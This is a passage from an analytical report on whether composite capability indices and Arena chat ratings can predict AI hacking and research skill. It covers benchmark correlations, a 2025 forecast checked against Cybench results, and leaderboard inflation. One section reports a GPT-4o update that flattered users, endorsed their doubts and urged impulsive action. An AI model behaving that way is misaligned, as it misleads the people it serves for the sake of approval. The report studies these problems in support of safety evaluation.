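As in Ren and colleagues' study, these correlations are high partly because the models differ so much. Epoch AI notes that METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. An R-squared of 0.85 means that ability accounts for 85 parts out of 100 of the variance in (log) time horizon, leaving 15 unexplained. In a group of similar models whose abilities spread a third as widely, the part due to ability falls to a ninth, about 9.4, because variance goes with the square of the spread. If the unexplained part stays at 15, the R-squared drops to 9.4/24.4, or about 0.39. The relationship between ability and time horizon hasn't changed, but within this group ability is a much less reliable guide to which of two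 models has the longer horizon.

In late 2025, the ten leading models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another. Ho and colleagues' formula predicts that a gap of this size only doubles the time horizon. METR's measure also has too few hard tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can properly check the relationship among the models that matter most.

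Missing data also make the correlations less reliable. Most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, and people choose which models to run. If two benchmarks have only five models in common, their correlation can be 0.9 or 0.4 largely by luck.

### What one number leaves out

Studies differ considerably on how much of the variance in benchmark scores a single dimension captures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found 65.6% in 2024, according to the review of earlier work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

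Krakauer also split his models by period, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear. If general ability were breaking up into separate skills, a general score would become a worse guide to danger over time, but four models are too few to show that this is happening. With four models, there can be at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random.

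Epoch AI looked at what remains after removing the first dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of the data behind ECI, the first component took about half the variance and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight in second component |
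|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building in a video game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than expected for its general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

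Agentic skill therefore does load on the second dimension. It is unclear whether hacking skill does too, because the listed weights include no hacking benchmarks. Any that were in the data had weights between -0.26 and 0.26. Real attacks are long agentic tasks, so hacking skill could plausibly load in the same direction, but the analysis doesn't show this.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work to improve all of them. Past benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. In a deep world, a rise in the general index would bring more hacking skill whether or not anyone trained for it. In a contingent world, hacking skill would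 depend on how much a developer had invested in it or a similar skill, and the past correlation could disappear as soon as a company changed its priorities. Epoch AI takes the second component as a little evidence for the contingent view.

A 2026 version of the index scores each model on four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-and-answer tests. It predicted held-out scores considerably better than a one-dimensional version. The biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, fell on the science axis along with ordinary graduate-level science questions, well apart from the agentic tasks. A model could therefore gain a lot of hazardous knowledge without becoming much better at long tasks, or the reverse. The axes are less certain than their names suggest, because only 6% of the possible scores existed and the fit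 produced a single set of axes only after its builders added assumptions, such as that newer models in a family tend to be better.

### Some of the link to danger is built in

The current ECI includes Cybench, a set of hacking exercises; ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit real software flaws; PostTrainBench, in which models train other models; and METR's time horizon. Any correlation between ECI and one of these measures is partly due to that measure being used to calculate ECI.

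If an index is the plain average of several uncorrelated, equally variable benchmarks, each benchmark will still correlate with the index, at 1 divided by the square root of the number of benchmarks. That correlation is 0.13 with 59 benchmarks and 0.5 with four. ECI is more complicated than an average, but it accepts models with as few as four usable scores, so a single strong hacking result could noticeably raise the ECI score of a model with few other results.

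The effect on the whole general index is probably small for hacking, because it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Autonomy is a larger concern because the index also includes many other agentic tests, including Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and the Remote Labor Index. The R-squared of 0.85 avoids the most serious part of this problem because Ho and colleagues' list of benchmarks included Cybench but not METR's time horizon. If the comparison is repeated with today's index, it would be better to refit the index without METR's results first.

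Circularity also weakens the practical case for using the index as a trigger. If the index indicates hacking ability only because it already includes hacking test results, it doesn't save the developer any testing.

Epoch AI has built a separate cyber index from 34 additional benchmarks, but it scales the index to rise at the same overall pace as its general one. Comparing the two therefore cannot show whether hacking skill improves faster than general capability in the long run. The cyber index can still show sudden jumps. For example, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend.

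### Do the gaps between scores mean anything?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises a more basic objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which a point is always the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. We need such a scale to say that one model improved more than another.

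The size of the gaps in ECI comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve makes the step from 50% to 88% twice as large as the step from 27% to 50%. If expected scores rose in a straight line instead, it would be only about 1.65 times as large. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did (an R-squared of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data don't settle which spacing is right.

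Lewis considers this a fairly minor issue because the models stay in the same order and the broad picture changes little. He is more worried that benchmark designers keep adjusting their tests to the latest models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics and coding, where reasoning models excel. That could make progress appear to speed up even if it hasn't.

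Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found such a speed-up in ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Lewis replies that the measures may share a flaw, because METR's tasks have a similar break between a set of very short tasks and longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not targeted WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools.

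The time horizon has the same problem, and it is easier to see there. METR's figure was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If those minutes were amounts of capability, that one version update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's tasks, and on that scale the steep curve becomes roughly a straight line.

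Epoch AI describes ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but concedes that other things people care about need not be linear in it. Lewis's argument counts heavily against the claim that equal rises are equally impressive. It counts much less against using the index to decide when to test, because a rule such as "run a full evaluation on any model above 155" needs only the order of the models. Stretching the scale would change the threshold's value but not which models cross it. Lewis also accepts that a measure can be shown to be useful by predicting outcomes.

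Rules based on gains depend more on the choice of scale. "Test after any rise of five points" assumes that five points mean the same at 130 and at 160. A developer can avoid that assumption by using both models' scores instead of only the difference. If the last fully tested model scored 150 and the new one scores 155, the developer can check how much earlier models with about those scores differed on hacking tests, though there may be few such pairs. Correlations between gains also depend on the scale, because stretching one part of either scale can change them, so a convincing result should hold up under more than one reasonable scale.

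### Chat ratings and composite scores as summaries

A composite such as ECI summarizes general ability better than Arena ratings do. ECI includes no chat votes, because Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style results that do not fit on a scale from 0 to 1. In Ren and colleagues' data, Arena ratings correlated with general capability at 0.621. That would be near the bottom of the range for ECI's own components, although their correlations with the index are inflated because they are part of it.

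ECI also comes closer than a chat rating to measuring a model's best performance. When a model has results at several levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark.

Chat ratings are available sooner, since an ECI score requires at least four benchmark results and METR needs one to two weeks to produce a time horizon. But ordinary benchmarks take only days, so the delay is not a major obstacle to using a composite before launch. Both scores would be less reliable for a model trained narrowly for hacking. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field, and few Arena voters ask for anything that would reveal hacking skill.

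## A 2025 forecast of hacking and AI research skill from chat ratings

The most direct attempt to get from chat ratings to hacking and AI research skill is a set of forecasts that have since come due. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used Arena ratings to predict how well the best AI agents would do on three automated tests at the start of 2026:

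- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real Python projects.
- Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional hacking competitions. In the usual version, the model has to do each task from start to finish without hints about the steps in between.
- RE-Bench, built by METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2. The code that the model starts with scores 0 and a baseline set by human experts scores 1, so a very good model can score above 1.

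Cybench and RE-Bench come from the cheap end of dangerous-capability evaluation. SWE-bench Verified is an ordinary programming benchmark.

### From a date to a rating, and from a rating to a score

The first step is a straight line fitted to the ratings of leading models:

rating = 159.42 × release date − 321,514.88

The date is in decimal years, so mid-2025 is 2025.5. The line gives 1,470 for 1 January 2026. It rises by about 159 points a year, so each new leader should win about 71% of votes against the leader from a year earlier.

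The second step turns the rating, R, into a test score with a *sigmoid*, the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index:

score = L / (1 + e^(−(cR + d)))

L is the highest possible score. The constants c and d set how steeply and where the curve rises. Pimpale and colleagues fitted them separately for each test.

Substituting the first equation into the second replaces R with a linear function of the date, so the forecast is a sigmoid in the date alone. The forecast for January 2026 therefore doesn't use any model's actual rating from that month. An accurate forecast would show that ratings and test scores had both kept to their earlier trends, but not that a model with a surprisingly high rating is also surprisingly good at hacking. A developer would need to know that before using ratings as a trigger.

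The forecast uses ratings as an intermediate step because few leading models had agent scores in early 2025, and a curve fitted directly from release dates to scores would depend on those few. Ratings and release dates are public for many more models, so the line fitted to them can use more data than the sigmoid.

### A backtest on ordinary benchmarks

In a backtest, forecasters fit their method to older models and check its predictions against known results for newer ones. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open models. They compared chat ratings with three other predictors: the date, the computing used in training, and the first principal component of the benchmark results, a general capability score like the one in *Safetywashing*.

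| Route to the benchmark score | Error (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| From the first principal component | 0.068 |
| From the chat rating | 0.080 |
| From training compute | 0.102 |
| From release date | 0.146 |
| From release date, through the first principal component | 0.082 |
| From release date, through the chat rating | 0.095 |
| From training compute, through the chat rating | 0.197 |

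Forecasts from chat ratings had an error of 0.080, or 8 percentage points. This was nearly as low as the error from the general capability score, and both predicted better than compute or date alone. Using a rating estimated from the date instead of the actual rating raised the error to 0.095. Estimating the rating from training compute was far worse, so compute was evidently a poor predictor of what voters would like.

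Chat ratings also agreed fairly well with the general capability score, with an R-squared of 0.74, or a correlation of about 0.86. Ren and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.621, but they used different models and correlated ranks.

None of the six benchmarks tests a dangerous capability. They cover skills such as answering graduate-level science questions, solving competition mathematics problems and following written instructions, and none requires a model to work as an agent. The backtest therefore checks the method on the kind of task where chat ratings are most likely to predict performance, because Arena's visitors ask for help with such tasks but seldom with hacking.

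In the paper's own agent results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal ratings but unequal scores. A curve that predicts agent scores from ratings alone would give both models about the same score, so it can't account for the difference.

The main forecasts used chat ratings, even though the general capability score had smaller errors in the backtest. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary from Apollo Research, where several of the researchers worked, gives data availability as part of the reason. Developers of leading closed models often do not publish their training compute or benchmark results obtained under comparable conditions, but anyone can look up a model's release date and Arena rating.

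### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast assumes a basic *scaffold*, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the output. They ran 17 models this way on SWE-bench Verified. The high-elicitation forecast uses the best published scores, which usually came from carefully tuned agents. RE-Bench had no such published scores, so they made only a low-elicitation forecast for it.

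For January 2026, the method predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified at low elicitation and 87% at high elicitation. It predicted 55% and 66% on Cybench, and 0.73 on RE-Bench. The gap between the two levels is 33 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11 on Cybench. Apollo Research attributed the smaller gap to how little effort had gone into tuning agents for Cybench.

The forecast also estimated that agents would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029) and in June 2027 with low elicitation. On RE-Bench, agents would reach the expert level of 1.0 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

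The intervals come from *bootstrapping*. The researchers randomly drew a new set of models from the original set, allowing repeats, then refitted the method and recorded the date it gave. They did this 10,000 times. The spread of dates shows how much the answer depends on which models were in the data. It doesn't account for developers building models in a new way, because every redrawn set contains only models from the original set.

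### What agents scored

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best published results at the end of 2025, collected to resolve the forecasts in an AI Digest survey of 421 people. The respondents, mostly fairly junior AI professionals, had forecast the same three tests about a year ahead, so their median answers are a useful comparison.

| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best published result, end of 2025 |
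|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best published results can fairly be compared only with the high-elicitation forecasts. The method's forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, while the survey's were 7 points too high and 20 points too low. The low-elicitation forecasts assume the simple scaffold, so a record score from a different set-up doesn't show whether they were right.

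This also complicates the RE-Bench result, the largest miss in the table relative to its forecast. The 1.13 is the average score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Leaving out two tasks cannot explain the miss, because the model would have averaged 0.81 even if it had scored zero on both. A better scaffold or more computing could explain some of it. The survey's respondents were almost exactly right with 1.1, and Epoch AI reports that the more optimistic among them expected developers to optimise heavily for tasks like these, where feedback is quick. A forecast based only on the trend in past chat ratings cannot account for that.

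Epoch AI does not name the model that scored 82% on Cybench or say how many attempts it had, and a model allowed several attempts at each task will solve more of them. Anthropic withheld a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking skill. In April 2026, the model's *System Card* (2026) reported that it had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was given. It succeeded on all ten attempts at each task, so its single-attempt score was 100%.

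Anthropic left out the other five tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure. If Mythos Preview had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark, and solving one would have raised its score to the forecast's 90%. It very probably reached 90% about eight months before the central estimate, at the very start of the 95% interval.

Anthropic also corrected a flaw in its Cybench grading that had marked some successful answers as failures, so some of its earlier published scores may have been too low. If the 82% score was one of them, the forecast missed by more than 16 points.

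### Which step went wrong?

A two-step forecast can fail because the ratings did not follow the line, or because a given rating no longer corresponded to the same test score. Both sigmoids rise with the rating, so if the line had put the rating too low, both forecasts would have been too low. But the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high and the Cybench forecast was too low, so no single rating could have corrected both. At least one of the errors must therefore come from the second step, whatever the actual ratings were.

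The size of that conflict can be estimated from the forecasts themselves. The two high-elicitation figures for Cybench, 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December, fit a curve of roughly this form:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.66 + 0.010 × (R − 1470))))

This curve is reconstructed from rounded numbers, and the December date is the middle of a range of dates, so it supports only rough comparisons. On it, the best model would have needed a rating of about 1,555 to score 82%. A similar curve for SWE-bench Verified, based on forecasts of 87% in January and 90% around March, gives a rating of about 1,425, or about 130 points lower, for the actual score of 80.9%.

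The actual top rating was between them. AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* lists Gemini 3 Pro first with 1,489. The article is an undated repost, but its top four models are in the same order as on the 16 January leaderboard recorded in MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026). Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gave the model 1,501 at its launch two months earlier. Taken at face value, the 1,489 rating means that the line's forecast of 1,470 was good, only 19 points too low.

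If the line had predicted the rating of 1,489 exactly, the Cybench forecast would have been about 70% instead of 66%, still 12 points too low. So about a quarter of the miss comes from predicting the rating, and three quarters from using the rating to predict the Cybench score.

But ratings from 2026 may not be on the same scale as those from early 2025. Pimpale and colleagues used ratings of 1,284 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1,335 for OpenAI's o1. In November 2025, LMArena's multi-turn leaderboard listed them at 1,387 and 1,383. Neither model had changed, but Claude's rating was 103 points higher and o1's was 48 points higher. Part of the difference may come from comparing the multi-turn leaderboard with the overall one.

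Leads over older models are safer to compare than ratings. The line predicted that the best model of January 2026 would be rated 135 points above o1 and 186 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1,489 was only 106 and 102 points above those models' later ratings. By this measure, the leading models gained less in chat than forecast and much more on Cybench. On the early 2025 scale, Gemini 3 Pro's rating would be between 1,386 and 1,441, which the curve converts to a Cybench score of about 45% to 59%. This second step, from rating to Cybench score, would therefore have missed by 23 to 37 percentage points. The first step's overestimate of the rating would have offset part of that miss, making the final forecast look better than it should have.

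Either way, most of the error in the Cybench forecast came from predicting hacking scores from chat ratings. Agents at the end of 2025 were considerably better at hacking than agents with the same chat rating had been a year earlier.

### Why the same rating came to mean more hacking skill

Reasoning models are the most likely cause. Apollo Research warned at the time that nearly all the models in the data had improved mainly through larger training runs, and that the forecasts did not account for models that improve by working at length on a problem. The only exception was an o1 agent in the high-elicitation results. Some of the researchers already thought their estimates were too conservative for this reason. In the speed-up Epoch AI found, the top score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

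Voters noticed much less of this. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from October 2025 lists the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro first with a rating of 1,451, and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, at 1,440. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. Long reasoning helps most on tasks where a model can try something, see it fail and try again, such as capture-the-flag, and someone who asks for a recipe or a cover letter may hardly notice it.

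Reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation, because they should have pushed SWE-bench Verified above its forecast too. Elicitation probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. By early 2025 many companies were competing on SWE-bench Verified and had tuned their agents for it, so the high-elicitation data already included much of the available gain. Hardly anyone had done the same for Cybench, so even its high-elicitation data did not reflect very high elicitation, and later developers had more room to improve.

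SWE-bench Verified was also running out of solvable problems. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of its questions are faulty, and an S-curve that levels off at 100% will predict scores that are too high if the real ceiling is nearer 90%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the whole shortfall, because the models it has run had together solved 87% of the problems, more than the best single score. A forecast made without chat ratings was also too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that the group had expected 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

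Another reason the survey's Cybench forecast missed is that many respondents thought developers would hesitate to publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but developers published them anyway.

Small samples made all of these forecasts fragile. There are never many leading models at one time, and only some of them had agent results. The interval for 90% on Cybench covers three years, and the one for expert-level RE-Bench covers nearly eight. Models probably reached both marks within those intervals, but this only weakly supports the method, because such wide intervals would have contained almost any plausible outcome. A date that might be off by two years is also of little use to someone deciding when to book expert testers.

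The last cause is that Arena changed its vote processing several times between the forecast and its due date. In July 2025 it began limiting how often the most repeated requests count, which removed around 10% of votes, and gave more weight to pairs of models that had been compared less often. In September it began discarding votes from users with abnormal voting patterns, and in January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently to all votes. Arena says this last change barely altered the rankings, though scores on leaderboards with few votes could move more.

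A correction for style probably matters more. Arena developed a way to separate the effect of an answer's length and formatting from that of its content, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating rose substantially as a result. By August 2025, Arena was applying such a correction to ordinary chat ratings by default. That would help explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained twice as many points as o1 even though neither model had changed. It also means that old ratings can't be converted to new ones by adding a fixed number of points.

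The first step has been much less accurate since January 2026. For 22 November, the line predicted a top rating of about 1,612, but the leader on Arena's board had 1,527. The top rating had risen by about 38 points since January, compared with a predicted rise of about 142. Even the 38-point rise is not fully comparable with earlier gains, because in May Arena began to count votes from a new source with longer and harder requests. At a rating of 1,527, the Cybench curve predicts a score of about 77%, but Mythos Preview had solved every task it was given seven months earlier.

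Mythos Preview's results also show a limit of forecasting Cybench scores. Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be very informative about leading models and prefers tests on real software. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source programs from short descriptions, Mythos Preview scored 83% with one attempt at each flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Once every strong model scores near 100% on Cybench, even a perfect forecast of a model's score would not show whether it can attack real systems or only win hacking competitions.

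Benchmark scores are easier to forecast than a developer's judgement of danger. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. OpenAI made both changes. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expert training.

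## Chat ratings that rose without a matching rise in ability

During 2025, hacking scores rose faster than forecasters had expected from chat ratings. The same year, a model launch by Meta, an update that OpenAI withdrew within days and a study of the Arena all showed that people's approval can also rise for reasons other than ability.

### Publishing the best of several noisy ratings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models. It found that a developer could test several unreleased variants under codenames and publish only the one with the highest rating. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with both companies on the leaderboard.

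Choosing the highest-rated variant raises a rating even when all the variants are identical, because each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same version of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, which extend about two standard errors each way, the standard error is about 11 points.

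A developer who tests several copies of a model and publishes the highest rating will, on average, overstate the model's true rating, which testing one copy would not do. The table gives the expected excess if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Identical copies tested | Expected excess in standard errors | Expected excess in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
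| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

For comparison, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on the Arena's board in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text but about 100 points for 10 in a summary box. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. The objection is fair because the gain is proportional to the spread. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65.

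LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to a rating. That implies a standard error of about 5 points, close to what 3,000 votes between evenly matched models should give. LMArena adds that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. If the Arena combines 2,000 votes from before the choice with 2,000 from after it, half the excess remains, and with 18,000 later votes only a tenth does. If more than ten variants had been in testing at once, LMArena promised to label the rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

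Luck therefore affects ratings only temporarily, but real differences in appeal between variants last. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The version that voters like best may not be the most capable, though LMArena considers it a benefit that the Arena helps developers find their best models.

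### Training on the questions voters ask

Developers also receive the questions that Arena visitors put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They attribute 29.7% to models with downloadable files and 8.9% to fully open-source ones. LMArena disputed these figures for open models and put the share at 40.9%, but the disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%.

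To test how useful Arena data is, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters, keeping the amount of training constant and changing only the share of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
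|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rates are against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is equivalent to about 200 rating points, with no improvement in academic knowledge. However, an AI model judged the answers, and LMArena says the result therefore does not apply to its human votes. The copies trained on Arena data may also have become better at the kinds of requests that visitors make, which a knowledge test like MMLU wouldn't show. The experiment makes it plausible that practice on one kind of question could produce a large rating gain, but it doesn't show how much of any published rating came from such practice.

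### Llama 4 Maverick: second place and thirty-second

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

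LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Meta denied training its models on test sets.

The Arena's style correction moved the experimental version from second to fifth. If style were the whole explanation, the correction should have moved it much closer to the released version's 32nd place. But ranks exaggerate small differences, and The Decoder notes that the gaps between models were often marginal. It gives no rating for the released version, so the drop in points between the two versions is unknown.

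Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released version a general capability score of 132 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranked it 15th of 101 models at release. That ranking and the chat ranking cover different models, but they suggest that second place was too high for Maverick's general ability and 32nd too low.

Voters also had little chance to notice that Maverick struggled with long texts. In a test of story comprehension, it scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Singh and colleagues report that the Arena limited requests to 12,000 characters at the time, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English.

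### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be more *sycophantic* than the last, meaning more eager to please at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

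OpenAI trains such updates partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

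The same preference then helped the update pass its checks. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

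OpenAI published no figures from the user trial and no Arena rating for the update, so the case doesn't show how many rating points flattery adds. OpenAI's account is also an early assessment that doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. Still, people in the trial gave much the same kind of feedback as Arena voters, and they favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

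OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Such an update can raise users' ratings without making the model better at hacking or biology. If higher ratings triggered a full evaluation, specialists could spend weeks testing a model when only its manner had changed.

### What a change in rating consists of

A change in a model's rating can be written as a sum:

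change in rating = ability on the questions users ask + style and length + agreement with the user + refusals + luck and selection

The parts of a rating gain can be added because ratings measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale. If one improvement doubles the odds and another triples them, the odds rise sixfold and the rating rises by the sum of the two gains. In practice the parts overlap, since a longer answer may also be more accurate, and only some of them have been estimated.

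*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of how accuracy and style affect an answer's odds of winning. It uses 115,396 Arena votes from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025, and an AI model scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. The table shows the paper's results for a voter with average tastes and adds the equivalent rating gaps.

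| Difference between two otherwise similar answers | Share of votes for the first answer | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% | 173 |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% | 49 |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | 70 |
| Contains a table | 54% | 28 |

Voters strongly penalize bad answers but barely distinguish good answers from perfect ones. If the leading models now make mostly small mistakes, correcting them will earn few votes. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. Both findings depend on the AI judge's accuracy ratings. A second judge put an estimated 81% of answers in the same broad accuracy band as the first, and random rating errors would make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is.

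Ability still explains a large part of the progress that users notice. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how much more value people got from the models available in July 2025 than from those available a year earlier. It attributes 61% of the gain to "model intelligence", measured by benchmark results, reasoning ability and the amount of text a model can handle. For coding, the share was 71%. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain for practical guidance.

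Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards rose, even within individual voters. This rise does not belong in the sum because it affects both models in a comparison.

Agreement with the user is harder to measure, and the nearest evidence is about tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, LMArena, April 2025) reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons. After a correction for length and formatting, a very positive tone had about an eighth of the effect of length. Tone is a poor substitute for agreement, though, because an answer can correct the user cheerfully or endorse a bad plan neutrally.

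Refusals can change a model's rating without changing its skills. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model wins half its votes, and safety training then makes it refuse 10% of requests and lose all of those votes. Its share of wins falls to 45%, which lowers its rating by about 35 points. If the developer later removes those refusals, the rating rises by the same amount without any gain in skill.

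### What style control removes

The Arena's correction for style, called *style control*, adds four features of the answers to the rating formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it in this form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, those wins raise the weight on length rather than the models' strengths.

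For each feature, LMSYS subtracts one answer's count from the other's and divides by their total, so a difference of 20 tokens is 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then puts the four features on a common scale. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Between evenly matched models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time.

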